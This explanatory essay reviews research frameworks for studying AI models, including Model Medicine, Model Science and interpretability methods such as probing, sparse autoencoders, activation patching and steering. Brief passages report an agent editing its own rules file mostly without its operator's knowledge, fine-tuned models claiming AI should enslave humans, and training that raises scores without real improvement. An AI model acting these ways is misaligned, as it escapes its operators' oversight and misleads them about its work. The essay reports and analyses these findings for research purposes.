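Researchers study the algorithmic level from outside by looking for patterns in a model's errors. Campbell and colleagues tested models that process both images and text on visual search, a standard task in psychology. The models easily found an object with a distinctive feature. When the target was defined by a combination of features, such as a particular colour and shape, their accuracy fell as the number of other objects rose. They also attached features to the wrong objects, as a person might when shown a red square and a blue circle and later remembering a red circle. These errors increased with the potential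 for confusion between features, which suggests that the models process many objects at once using shared representations. However, other procedures could produce similar errors.

At the implementation level, researchers examine a model's weights and activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they have an advantage over neuroscientists because we have a very good understanding of the hardware and software that run a language model. We still don't know what most of the individual weights are for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that, without some way to interpret a trained network, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially. We could call its vectors the representations and its whole calculation the algorithm, but that wouldn't tell us anything about how it counts letters.

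Marr's levels are therefore better for sorting explanations than for finding them. They also don't fit neural networks neatly. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, because the procedure is written down only in the weights that carry it out.

### Psychological tests on models

Psychologists have many methods for inferring what people don't report about themselves. The Implicit Association Test, for example, measures how quickly people pair social groups with positive or negative words. In 2024, Bai and colleagues adapted it for language models by asking the models to match words such as "home", "salary" and "wedding" with either "Julia" or "Ben". GPT-4 often matched Julia with home and wedding and Ben with salary and management. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotyping.

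The objection to such tests is that they may measure something different in a model than in a person, even when the results look the same. The human version is informative because it relies on reaction times, which people can't easily control. The version for models lacks this feature because it records which name the model chooses. A model may also have read about the test, and its choices may reflect how often words occur together in text. Those choices would still matter to a company using the model to assess job applicants, but they wouldn't show that the model has an attitude like a person's.

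Marjieh and colleagues raised a similar problem in 2024 when they asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours are. The ratings reproduced the colour wheel, although the models had learned mostly from text. A person's ratings reveal something about colour vision, but a model can learn the same pattern from how people write about colours. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how a question is worded. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and distinguish it from performance in a particular test.

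Human psychology can nevertheless suggest useful experiments. People become worse at some tasks, such as recognising faces or learning the hidden rules of an artificial grammar, when they reason aloud. Liu, Geng and colleagues used this research in 2024 to choose tasks for AI models, and found several on which written reasoning made the models worse too, though perhaps for different reasons.

Psychological methods also appear in university teaching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has chapters on the behaviour of language models and on cognitive perspectives.

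In March 2026, *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) reported a larger experiment, with a design borrowed from behavioural genetics, the study of how genes and environment together shape behaviour. Jihoon Jeong, a physician and researcher at the South Korean institute DGIST, treated a model's weights as its genes and its instructions and surroundings as its environment. He placed 720 AI agents in a simulated economy, where they traded, negotiated and managed resources to survive. The agents ran on EXAONE 3.5, Mistral 7B, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, and made 24,923 decisions across 60 controlled experiments.

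Agents using Mistral survived 95% of the time when told to play a citizen but 15% of the time when told to play a merchant, while the role mattered much less for agents using Haiku. Jeong also tested whether the effect of the language condition depended on which model an agent used. The p-value was 0.039, which means that a result at least this strong would appear about 4% of the time if there were no such dependence. Jeong describes this interaction as confirmed, but the evidence is weak for a study that measured many things. The evidence that the models differed in survival was much stronger, with a p-value of 0.00005.

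One of Jeong's indices also doesn't match its definition. He defines persona sensitivity as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates, which can't exceed 100 percentage points, yet he gives Mistral a value of 950. The value may be a ratio, which becomes very large when the worst survival rate is close to zero.

The psychological labels raise the same problem as the association test. Haiku's agents wrote about their uncertainty under pressure, and Jeong called their character "The Neurotic Poet". Such comments might be a sign of anxiety in a person, but a model may write them because its developer's training encouraged those phrases. Jeong suggests that training may also explain Haiku's unusually stable behaviour. He lists several Claude and Gemini systems as research collaborators and credits them with substantial work on design and analysis. Two of the four models he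 studied came from the same families, which could have biased the interpretation.

Jeong acknowledges that survival is a crude measure of temperament, since an agent might survive because it follows instructions well, recovers from setbacks, or happens to suit its role. He also notes that the simulation may not resemble ordinary use, and that he had no normal range to judge any model against. He therefore compares the data to medical case reports, which are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for validating diagnostic tools.

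### Model Medicine

Jeong argues that research on the insides of models has reached the stage of anatomy. An anatomist can describe the liver without being able to diagnose or treat hepatitis. AI researchers can likewise identify parts of a model, he says, but they have no systematic way to recognise a disorder, distinguish it from similar ones and choose a treatment. He divides the work into fifteen subdisciplines:

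| Division | Subdisciplines |
|---|---|
| Basic Model Sciences | Anatomy, physiology, genetics, biochemistry, developmental biology |
| Clinical Model Sciences | Semiology (describing signs and symptoms), nosology (classifying disorders), diagnostics, therapeutics, preventive medicine |
| Model Public Health | Epidemiology, ecology, human–AI coevolutionary medicine |
| Model Architectural Medicine | Layered core theory (a proposed way to organise weights), phylogenetics |

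Much of this renames existing work. Jeong describes benchmarks as diagnostic tests, fine-tuning as therapy, and filtering training data as prevention. The stated purpose is to show researchers how their work is connected and where the gaps are.

His main working tool is Neural MRI, an open-source program that offers five views of a model, each named after a type of brain scan. The views show the model's layout, weight statistics, activations on a given input, the routes by which information reaches the output, and anomalies such as successive layers with nearly identical outputs. The program traces the routes by disrupting activations at one place at a time and measuring how the output changes. It then produces a radiology-style report with findings, an overall impression and a recommendation.

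Jeong tested the tool in four cases, using small open-weight models. In the first, he scanned Google's Gemma-2-2B as it completed "The capital of France is" and judged it healthy. In the second, Gemma's activity was spread across all its layers, while nearly all the activity in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B was in two early components. Either model would look abnormal if the other were the standard, which casts doubt on the first judgement. Jeong therefore recommends comparing a model with itself, for instance before and after fine-tuning.

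In the third case, Jeong altered ten of Gemma's components in three ways each, and none of the 30 changes affected its most likely next word. In the fourth, he compared models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions). The tuned Gemma changed its answer in 8 of 24 tests. Llama's failures fell from 4 of 24 to 2. Jeong describes Gemma's new fragility as iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment.

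The Gemma comparison doesn't clearly support this diagnosis. Before tuning, the model's most likely next word was "a", which requires no knowledge of France, and afterwards it was "Paris". Because the two versions gave different answers, the test doesn't isolate a loss of robustness. Very small disturbances changed the tuned model's answer, so another word was probably almost as likely as "Paris" before any disturbance. Jeong also reports that a scan of the original model can predict how tuning will affect its robustness. This would be valuable, but three pairs of small models are too few to establish it.

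Other parts of Model Medicine are less developed. Jeong reports that his temperament index has no validation beyond initial case studies and that his diagnostic criteria have had limited testing. Three of the five layers in his diagnostic framework are only concepts, and the part on treatment is entirely theoretical.

A medical diagnosis helps a doctor work out what else to look for, how the illness will probably develop and which treatments may work. Most of Jeong's diagnoses don't yet help in this way. His "Shell Drift Syndrome", for example, is based on an AI agent that had permission to edit the file defining its personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of those changes itself, mostly without its operator's knowledge. Jeong requires four conditions for the syndrome: the agent can freely edit its instructions, it makes the edits itself, the edits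 accumulate in one direction, and nobody is monitoring them.

The name summarises these conditions but doesn't predict what will happen next. The last condition is especially odd, because the operator could remove the diagnosis just by watching the agent. The diagnosis would be more useful if researchers showed that such agents later break rules more often, or that limiting their edits prevents this. Jeong says the tools needed to decide whether the changes are harmful don't exist yet.

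The medical comparison has helped in one respect, by giving Jeong a good reason for caution. He first diagnosed Mistral with a disorder because of its behaviour in the simulation. He withdrew the diagnosis after comparing the simulation with a treadmill test, in which an irregular heartbeat under extreme effort doesn't by itself prove heart disease. So far, medical terms have added some discipline to the interpretation of results and many new names, but few tested predictions. The possible prediction about instruction tuning comes from measuring disturbed activations, and it would be just as good without the medical language.

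### Joining the communities

Biecek and colleagues propose Model Science as a common discipline for people who test, explain, control and adapt trained models. They draw on Rahwan and colleagues and on Ku and colleagues, and don't claim the underlying ideas are new. They expect critics to object that each piece already exists. They partly agree, but reply that the researchers don't know one another's work. For example, someone who studies the internals of image models often doesn't know who is doing the most closely related work on language models.

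This answer is plausible, but it relies on the authors' experience, not on a survey or citation study. Jeong also says the field is fragmented and proposes medicine as the shared framework. If several groups each propose a unifying framework, researchers may end up with more frameworks instead of a shared one. The case for Model Science will be stronger if joint work produces explanations that the separate communities would have missed.

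The table leaves out the science of training dynamics, which deals with how models change during training, and the study of model populations, which deals with how findings carry over between models.

| Proposal | What it studies | Main questions | Methods and evidence | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine behaviour | AI systems, alone, in groups and among people | What are a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution? | Randomised experiments, observational studies, population statistics | Has a research centre, focused largely on people's interaction with machines |
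| Cognitive science of models | Language models as information-processing systems | What problem does the model solve, by what procedure, and in what physical form? | Predictions from the training objective, error patterns, psychological tests, interventions | Many experiments and some teaching; the meaning of human tests is disputed |
| Model Medicine | A model together with its instructions and surroundings | What is wrong with it, and how can people diagnose, treat or prevent this? | Scans, disturbed activations, simulations, case reports | Working scanner and four small cases; no normal ranges or tested theory of treatment |
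| Model Science | The trained model, including single models in depth | Does it work, how does it work, and how can people change or adapt it? | Existing methods from several communities, with shared catalogues | A proposal; many components exist separately |

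## How does Model Science divide the work of analysing a model?

In a typical data science project, a team fits many models to one dataset and keeps the best. In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) want researchers to keep one trained model instead and vary the data to see how the model behaves. The data might come from later years, other countries or different equipment. Researchers can also make up inputs that nobody would collect, such as two loan applications that differ only in the postcode.

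The two approaches suit different questions. A bank with ten years of loan records can find out which of five models best predicts defaults in those records. To find out whether that model also works in a region where the bank has never lent money, it has to test the same model on new data.

Biecek and Samek see data science as a precedent for Model Science. The statistician John Tukey argued in 1962 that data analysis should be a science separate from mathematical statistics, and in 2001 William Cleveland proposed the name "data science" and a six-part plan for it. Biecek and Samek think large models now need similar attention because millions of people may use a single model and companies build many products on it.

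### From four pillars to four activities

The 2025 paper, published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, divided the work into four pillars. Verification covered whether a model works, Explanation how it works, Control how it should work, and Interface how people interact with it. In 2026, Biecek and colleagues replaced these with Verify, Explore, Steer and Refine.

| 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
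|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verify | Now includes red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures) |
| Explanation | Explore | Loses red teaming; otherwise similar |
| Control | Steer | Now limited to changing behaviour without retraining |
| – | Refine | New; covers how training and adaptation affect behaviour |
| Interface | – | No longer a separate part |

Control had included both training a model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers, and editing particular facts stored in a finished model's weights. Separating training from the rest makes sense because further training can change behaviour in unintended ways. But Refine doesn't fit well with holding one model fixed, since fine-tuning produces a second model. The 2025 paper had limited the discipline mainly to work done after a model has been developed.

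Biecek and colleagues give little explanation for the new list. They say it builds on discussions of the earlier version, but they don't say why it no longer includes Interface. In their replies to objections, they still describe the discipline as "verification, explanation, and control".

The evidence in the 2025 paper suggests that dropping Interface is a loss. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists often misread the output of explanation tools and became too confident in their models. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations can make people's decisions worse when the model is wrong, because people rely on it too much. A correct explanation can therefore do harm, and none of the four new activities clearly includes preventing this.

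### Verify

Verify is the work of testing whether a model performs reliably wherever people will use it. Its methods include benchmarks, red teaming and audits for bias, which produce failure cases, difficult test sets and audit reports. One study in the 2025 paper concerned Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription program. About 1% of its transcripts contained sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions included harmful or violent language. The problem was worse for people with aphasia, a language disorder, because Whisper filled their long pauses with made-up statements.

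The most concrete part of Verify is a scale of evaluation levels in the 2025 paper. It ranks tests by the data they use:

| Level | How people evaluate the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They don't, or they use it for a new task without checking it | Using a model built for adults on children |
| 1 | On its own training data | Judging a linear regression by how well it fits the sample |
| 2 | On separate data much like the training data | Splitting a dataset at random into training and test parts |
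| 3 | On data that differ in a chosen respect | Testing on a later year, another region or another device |
| 4 | On inputs meant to make it fail, without seeing inside it | Misstating a car's mileage to get cheaper insurance |
| 5 | On inputs meant to make it fail, with full access to its internals | Using downloaded weights to calculate which changes will fool it |

Biecek and Samek observe that people rarely test models at the higher levels. However, level 3 is already standard for auditors of large credit-scoring models. Level 1 is often acceptable for simple statistical models with strong assumptions about the data.

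The scale makes published scores easier to interpret. For example, the COVID-19 classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues studied were nearly perfect at level 2 and much worse at level 3.

Levels 1 to 3, though, depend on how much the test data differ from the training data, while levels 4 and 5 depend on what an attacker knows, so the five levels don't form a single progression. An insurer could spend months trying to trick its pricing model and never test it on customers from another country. The levels also have no pass mark, so "tested at level 3" could describe a model that failed.

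Two problems remain largely unsolved. A model that passes its tests at release can get worse as laws, users or attackers change, but methods for monitoring models continuously are underdeveloped. Models also increasingly work as parts of larger systems, where they search databases or run other programs. The whole system may fail even when each part passes its own test.

### Explore, Steer and Refine

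In Explore, researchers look for the computations that produce a model's behaviour. They can examine its weights and activations (white-box methods) or change its input and observe the output (black-box methods). The result should be an account of what the model relies on. Biecek and colleagues distinguish explanations that justify a decision to users from those that help developers question a model, and Model Science mainly requires the second kind.

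The main difficulty is checking whether an explanation is true, because nobody has an independent record of what the model relied on. Different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same model, and people can manipulate explanations. In a study by Baniecki and Biecek, small changes to the input made a supposedly interpretable classifier output pictures of cars as the explanation for its answer about a picture of a bird.

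Steer covers ways to change a trained model's behaviour without retraining it, such as stopping it from giving out dangerous knowledge or adapting it to one user's preferences. A common method is to raise or lower particular activations while the model runs. Steering produces an intervention with a measured effect. Researchers often can't explain why an intervention works, and they have no reliable way to find the few internal features, among the many in a large model, that matter for a particular danger.

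Refine covers how training and adaptation affect a model's behaviour. It should produce an improved model and an account of what else changed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning can also erase old knowledge, or teach a model to raise its training score without doing the task better. Developers can test for side effects they expect, but they still can't reliably predict new ones.

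### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A hospital wants to use a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When patients are too ill to stand, staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, which prints the word PORTABLE on the film.

To verify the model, the hospital runs it on 1,000 patients without pneumonia and gets 150 false alarms. Of these, 120 come from the 400 portable images and 30 from the 600 ordinary ones. The model also misses pneumonia in 20 of 200 portable images of patients who have it. The Verify step therefore gives the team a set of failures and a reason to suspect the portable machine.

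The cause could be the printed word, the poorer picture or the patient's posture. The team covers the word on the 120 images that caused false alarms, and the model changes its answer on 84 of them. When the team covers a patch of the same size elsewhere, only six answers change. The word is therefore a major cause, but 36 errors remain unexplained. The team also finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever the word is visible.

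The team steers the model by subtracting this pattern while the model runs, without changing its weights. False alarms on portable images fall to 48, but missed cases rise to 34. Apparently the model had identified some sick patients only by the word on their films. Removing the shortcut isn't enough, because the model is bad at reading portable images without it.

To refine the model, the team fine-tunes it on other portable images with the word covered, half of them from patients with pneumonia. This reduces both kinds of error on portable images but causes more false alarms on ordinary ones.

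| Version (invented figures) | False alarms, 400 portable images | False alarms, 600 ordinary images | Missed cases, 200 portable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| Steered | 48 | 30 | 34 |
| Refined | 40 | 48 | 18 |

Whether the refined version is best depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. The hospital must also verify this version again on new patients, because the team used the old ones to find the fault. Since fine-tuning changed the weights, the team can't assume its explanation of the original model still holds.

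### Two real cases

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar sequence on real models for four medical tasks, including detecting skin cancer in photographs and enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The false cues they studied included plasters on the skin, which appear mostly beside harmless lesions, and pacemakers in X-rays. They first look for unusual patterns in a model's explanations or activations, and experts decide whether the patterns reflect a false cue. The researchers then use a few confirmed examples to find more images with the same cue. Finally, they correct the model and test it again.

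Pahde and colleagues report that this made several types of network more robust against both natural cues and ones they had added. They also explain that such repairs are difficult because a skin cancer model, for example, may represent a lesion's colour and the patient's skin tone together, so removing one could damage the other. Unlike the invented hospital, they start with Explore and don't need to know about a failure beforehand. Samek co-wrote the paper, which appeared about seven months before he and Biecek proposed Model Science, so one group could already connect these activities without a new discipline.

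The other case is an audit of Sybil, a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. Many studies had compared Sybil's predictions with what later happened to patients. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) changed the scans instead. They used a generative model to replace lung nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous) with healthy-looking tissue, or to insert nodules in new places, and recorded how the estimated risk changed.

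In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the chest. The researchers also inserted 20 nodules into scans of 12 patients, at about 900 positions for each combination of nodule and patient. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper lungs, which is consistent with established medical risk models. But malignant nodules raised the predicted risk less near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually develops. Distance from the edge explained 7% of the variation by itself, and 46% once the analysis allowed for differences between nodules.

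The electrode result shows that such errors can occur, but one patient isn't enough to tell how common they are. The edited scans could also contain traces of the editing that affect Sybil. In a test with 40 samples, two radiologists couldn't reliably distinguish healthy-looking replacements from real tissue, although a model may detect things that people can't. As a check, the team replaced random parts of the lungs, which had almost no effect on the risk Sybil predicted.

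In the audit, Sobieski and colleagues also report that Sybil's output closely matches a sum of a background term, an effect for each nodule and an effect for each pair of nodules. This claim needs more caution because, with one or two nodules, the sum has as many adjustable terms as there are combinations to fit, so it matches perfectly whatever the model does. Only scans with at least three nodules test the claim.

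### Purposes or communities?

Biecek and colleagues call the four activities perspectives, but introduce each one as the work of a subcommunity. These subcommunities don't match the activities. Explainability researchers publish in different places from mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, but both groups explore models. Safety researchers may attack a model, steer it and retrain it in the same project. The four activities make more sense as purposes, and one team can pursue any of them.

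The categories overlap even when treated as purposes. The 2025 paper lists Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 red teaming of language models under Explanation, while the 2026 paper lists it under Verify. Raising an activation counts as Explore if the aim is to see what it does, and as Steer if the aim is to get a better answer. The Sybil audit both tests the model's reliability and explains its errors. The boundary between Steer and Refine is also unclear, because one method that Biecek and colleagues cite for Steer erases concepts from image generators by fine-tuning their weights.

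These overlaps are harmless for planning a project, but they would cause more trouble in the proposed catalogue of findings. The catalogue would link each entry to one activity, so two curators could file the same result under different activities.

Independent evidence suggests that Verify alone contains several research communities. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found six approaches to evaluation, ranging from ordinary benchmarking to safety tests and studies of real-world effects. The survey excludes research on how models work inside. They report that the groups often work in isolation and use the same terms differently. For example, regulators may use "capability evaluation" to mean checking whether a system is safe to release, while a company uses it to mean checking whether the system can do a job.

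This supports the complaint that research on models is fragmented. The survey classified papers by their goals, methods and research culture, so it shows that the groups differ, but it is weaker evidence that they don't read each other's work.

Jeong divides the work differently, separating model anatomy, which covers a network's fixed structure, from model physiology, which covers how information moves through the network while it runs. Biecek and colleagues would put most of both under Explore.

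Marr's three levels, which Biecek and colleagues appeal to, give a good reason to want more than one kind of explanation, but not to divide a discipline into these four activities. All three levels are ways of describing a single system, so Explore could use all of them, but none covers testing the system's reliability, changing its behaviour or training it further. Tinbergen's question about how a behaviour develops is a closer match for Refine.

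### What medicine and agriculture can show

Biecek and colleagues conclude from medicine that specialised training has to develop alongside research. The Sybil audit supports this, since it needed radiologists as well as people who could build generative models. But medical schools grew because sick people needed doctors, and it isn't clear how many organisations need someone trained to study AI models in depth rather than someone who can test them well.

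Medicine also shows that people can achieve a lot before they understand a mechanism. Biecek and colleagues cite a history of aspirin. The drug had been on sale for about seventy years when John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. His discovery was valuable, but doctors were already using aspirin to treat pain.

The case for Model Science uses agriculture as an example of how shared infrastructure helps knowledge accumulate. Agricultural researchers keep seed collections and repeat trials at many sites, so one group can check another's results. In some ways this should be easier with AI models, because every copy of an open-weight model is identical, while no two fields are. But many companies keep their weights secret, and new models replace old ones quickly. Field trials also mostly compare crop yields, so they are more like benchmarks than explanations. Agriculture is therefore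 a good argument for sharing data and results, but it doesn't show that researchers should shift their effort from comparing models to explaining them.

### One discipline or several?

Biecek and colleagues answer the objection that every part of Model Science already exists by pointing to gaps between the communities working on those parts. For instance, someone auditing a classifier may never see the interpretability research that could explain its failure. Burden and colleagues' survey makes this more plausible, at least for evaluation. Still, Pahde and colleagues connected detection and repair within one group, so better contact between existing fields might be enough.

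Another objection is that integration may be premature. Separate communities have developed methods suited to their own questions, and merging them could weaken this expertise without producing anything new. Biecek and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say they only want shared vocabulary, standards and meeting places. They point to the Society for Neuroscience, which brought together researchers on the brain's anatomy, physiology and role in behaviour without abolishing any of these fields.

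This is a good reply for meeting places, which are easy to set up and to abandon if they don't help. It is also much more modest than the paper's call for a unified discipline. Shared standards are harder, because researchers first have to agree on what counts as evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that findings in that field will build on each other only once researchers share rules for inferring a mechanism from experimental results, and it proposes five principles for this. Mechanistic interpretability is just one part of Explore, so if it still needs such rules, common standards for all four activities are probably some way off.

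Biecek and colleagues want researchers to be able to publish studies of individual important models without also having to invent a method. They ask conferences to add a submission category for such work and create venues that cover all four activities. They also ask reviewers to judge these studies by the rigour of the analysis, the reliability of the evidence and how well the findings transfer, and funders to support catalogues over the long term. The request about transfer could undermine the others, because a fault that affects only one model may matter a great deal if millions of people use that model. Reviewers shouldn't reject a study of such a fault because other models don't share it.

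Most of the visible use of Model Science so far comes from Biecek's own circle. He directs the Centre for Credible AI in Warsaw, which calls him a "model scientist" on its website and lists a team for verification, exploration and control. He also co-wrote the Sybil audit, which cites the 2025 paper and is presented as a response to calls for stricter verification. Published criticism from independent groups is hard to find, perhaps because few of them have adopted the name.

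The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the Sybil audit in 2026, so a study of a single model can already be published there. But Sobieski and colleagues also presented a new auditing method, and it isn't clear that the reviewers would have accepted the findings about Sybil without it.

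## How do researchers find and test causes inside a model?

In the invented hospital example, the team found a pattern of activations that appeared with the word PORTABLE, then subtracted it to see whether the diagnoses changed. Observation alone could not have shown whether the pattern caused the false alarms or only occurred alongside their cause. Researchers have several methods for observing a model and several for changing it, and all of them have serious critics.

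### Who the explanation is for

In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) distinguish between justifying a decision and questioning a model. A customer whose bank has refused her a loan wants to know why, and may want to challenge the decision. She needs an explanation that is easy to understand. An engineer testing the bank's model for faults needs one that is faithful to the model, however complicated. Biecek and Samek want more research on explanations for engineers. They looked at recent, highly cited surveys of the field and found that most dealt with trust, fairness and users' rights.

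The two aims can conflict. Suppose a classifier detects a tumour because of a label on the scan. A map that highlights the tumour would reassure a doctor, but an engineer needs the map to highlight the label. Researchers sometimes grade explanation methods by how closely their maps match an expert's outline of the tumour. Biecek and Samek object that a mismatch may come from a fault in the model, which is what the engineer is looking for. This grading therefore penalises a method for exposing the fault.

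### Attribution

Attribution methods score each part of the input for its contribution to one output. The simplest use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when, say, a pixel gets slightly brighter. Others remove a part and measure how much the output changes. A part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is its average effect on the output when the parts are added one at a time to an empty input, taken over every possible order.

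These scores can contradict each other even on a tiny model. Imagine a classifier with an alarm score of min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if the film has a label in the left corner and x₂ is 1 if it has one in the right corner. A film with both labels has an alarm score of 1, and the methods give these results:

| Method | Left label | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one label | 0 | 0 |
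| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The alarm score would be 0 without the labels, but someone who used the gradient might conclude that they don't matter. None of the methods is wrong. The gradient shows that making one label slightly fainter wouldn't change the score, while the Shapley values divide up the effect of both labels together.

Biecek and Samek give a similar answer to the complaint that explanations conflict. They think that no single method is best, because methods measure different things, and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. This is convincing when we know how the model works, as we do here. In a real network, two maps may conflict because they measure different things or because one of them is wrong, and we can't tell which by looking at the maps. Covering both labels would show which is true in this example, but someone would first have to suspect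 that the labels mattered.

### Probing

A probe is a small program that tries to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for the word PORTABLE, researchers collect activations from X-rays with and without the word. They leave the model unchanged and choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 when the word is present and close to 0 when it isn't. Here h is the list of activations, and w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If the probe also works on new images, the activations contain information about the word.

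The rest of the model may not use the information a probe finds. An image classifier, for example, probably represents many details that play no part in a particular diagnosis. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

### Sparse autoencoders

For a probe, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find a model's features without such guidance. The idea behind it is that a model represents more features than it has activations at any one layer, by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. Only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder therefore approximates an activation vector x as

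x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where the d's are directions and the z's are amounts, most of them zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|), which keeps most of the amounts at zero. Researchers, or another language model, then read the texts that activate each direction and give it a name such as "legal terms".

A good approximation doesn't guarantee that the directions are the ones the model uses. Researchers normally can't check this because they have no list of the model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used artificial activations built from 3,200 features they had chosen. In their more realistic test, some features were much more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation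 in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the common features, which contribute most to the variation. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the failure depends heavily on the design.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two real language models, with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual quality measures detect real features, these versions should do much worse than fully trained ones. They did nearly as well:

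| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the approximation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description fits a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from the features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these versions was only partly random, because training could turn each of its random starting directions by up to about 37 degrees. With so many dimensions, that is enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 (where 1 is a perfect match) with almost any feature. The experiment shows that high scores don't prove an autoencoder has found the model's features, but it doesn't show that the features the autoencoder found are meaningless.

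*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a related test, in which the language model itself had random weights. Several common measures did not always clearly distinguish this untrained model's features from those of a trained one. This may be because the input text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. A feature that responds to legal terms would then reflect the text rather than anything the model had learned.

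Newer natural language autoencoders produce a written description instead of a list of features, and a second network tries to rebuild the activations from that description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recreate the activations, and it may not explain them.

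### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another run and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could use it to find where a language model looks up the city of a landmark.

1. They run a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save the activations. Before choosing a word, the model gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 3, so the model prefers Paris.
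2. They run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The difference is now −1, so the model prefers Rome.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer they overwrite the activations for the landmark's name with those saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The difference is now 2.

The usual summary is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

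recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1))/(3 − (−1)) = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The value can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

For these two prompts, the copied activations are enough to move the model three quarters of the way back to its clean preference. That doesn't mean this place holds three quarters of the mechanism. If the model stores the same information twice, another place might also have a recovery of 0.75, and the two would add up to 1.5. The result also doesn't show whether the model needs this place, which researchers can test by copying its activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the model still answers Paris, it has another route to the answer.

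The recovery also depends on whether it is calculated from logit differences or probabilities. If Paris and Rome are the only candidates, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for Paris. Applying the same formula to these probabilities gives a recovery of about 0.9 instead of 0.75.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters even more. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in different countries as well as different cities, so the patch may have carried over only "France", from which later layers computed "Paris". A corrupted prompt about a landmark in Lyon would keep the country the same and could help show whether the patch carried the city or only the country.

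Biecek and colleagues compare activation patching to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. The comparison better fits ablation, which means removing activations or setting them to zero. Patching is more like a transplant, and its advantage is that the copied activations come from a normal run of the model. Setting activations to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in use, causing it to fail for reasons unrelated to the function being studied.

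### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the direction, and α sets the strength. To find a direction for politeness, for example, researchers might subtract the average activations on rude texts from the average on polite ones. If adding this direction makes the model more polite, they have a useful way to control its politeness.

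Steering a model along a direction can change its output, but researchers still don't know whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it. Suppose a later layer calculates w·h, where w is the layer's weights and h is the activations. Steering along direction v with strength α changes the result by α(w·v), whether or not any real input ever moves the activations along v. Steering can therefore have a large effect even along a direction that the model never uses by itself.

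Removing the direction on ordinary inputs gives better evidence. If the model normally relies on it, the behaviour should weaken while unrelated abilities remain intact. Researchers also need to test random directions at the same strength, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

### From a readout to an experiment

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues combined observation and intervention to study the company's Claude models. They looked for concepts that a model uses in its reasoning without writing them down. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model might first identify the animal as a spider.

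A tool called the Jacobian lens finds a direction for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a slight change in a middle layer would alter the model's final activations, both at the current word and at later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for the whole vocabulary are W·J·h, where h is the activation vector, J is the average effect, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. In the middle layers, "spider" scored highly, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

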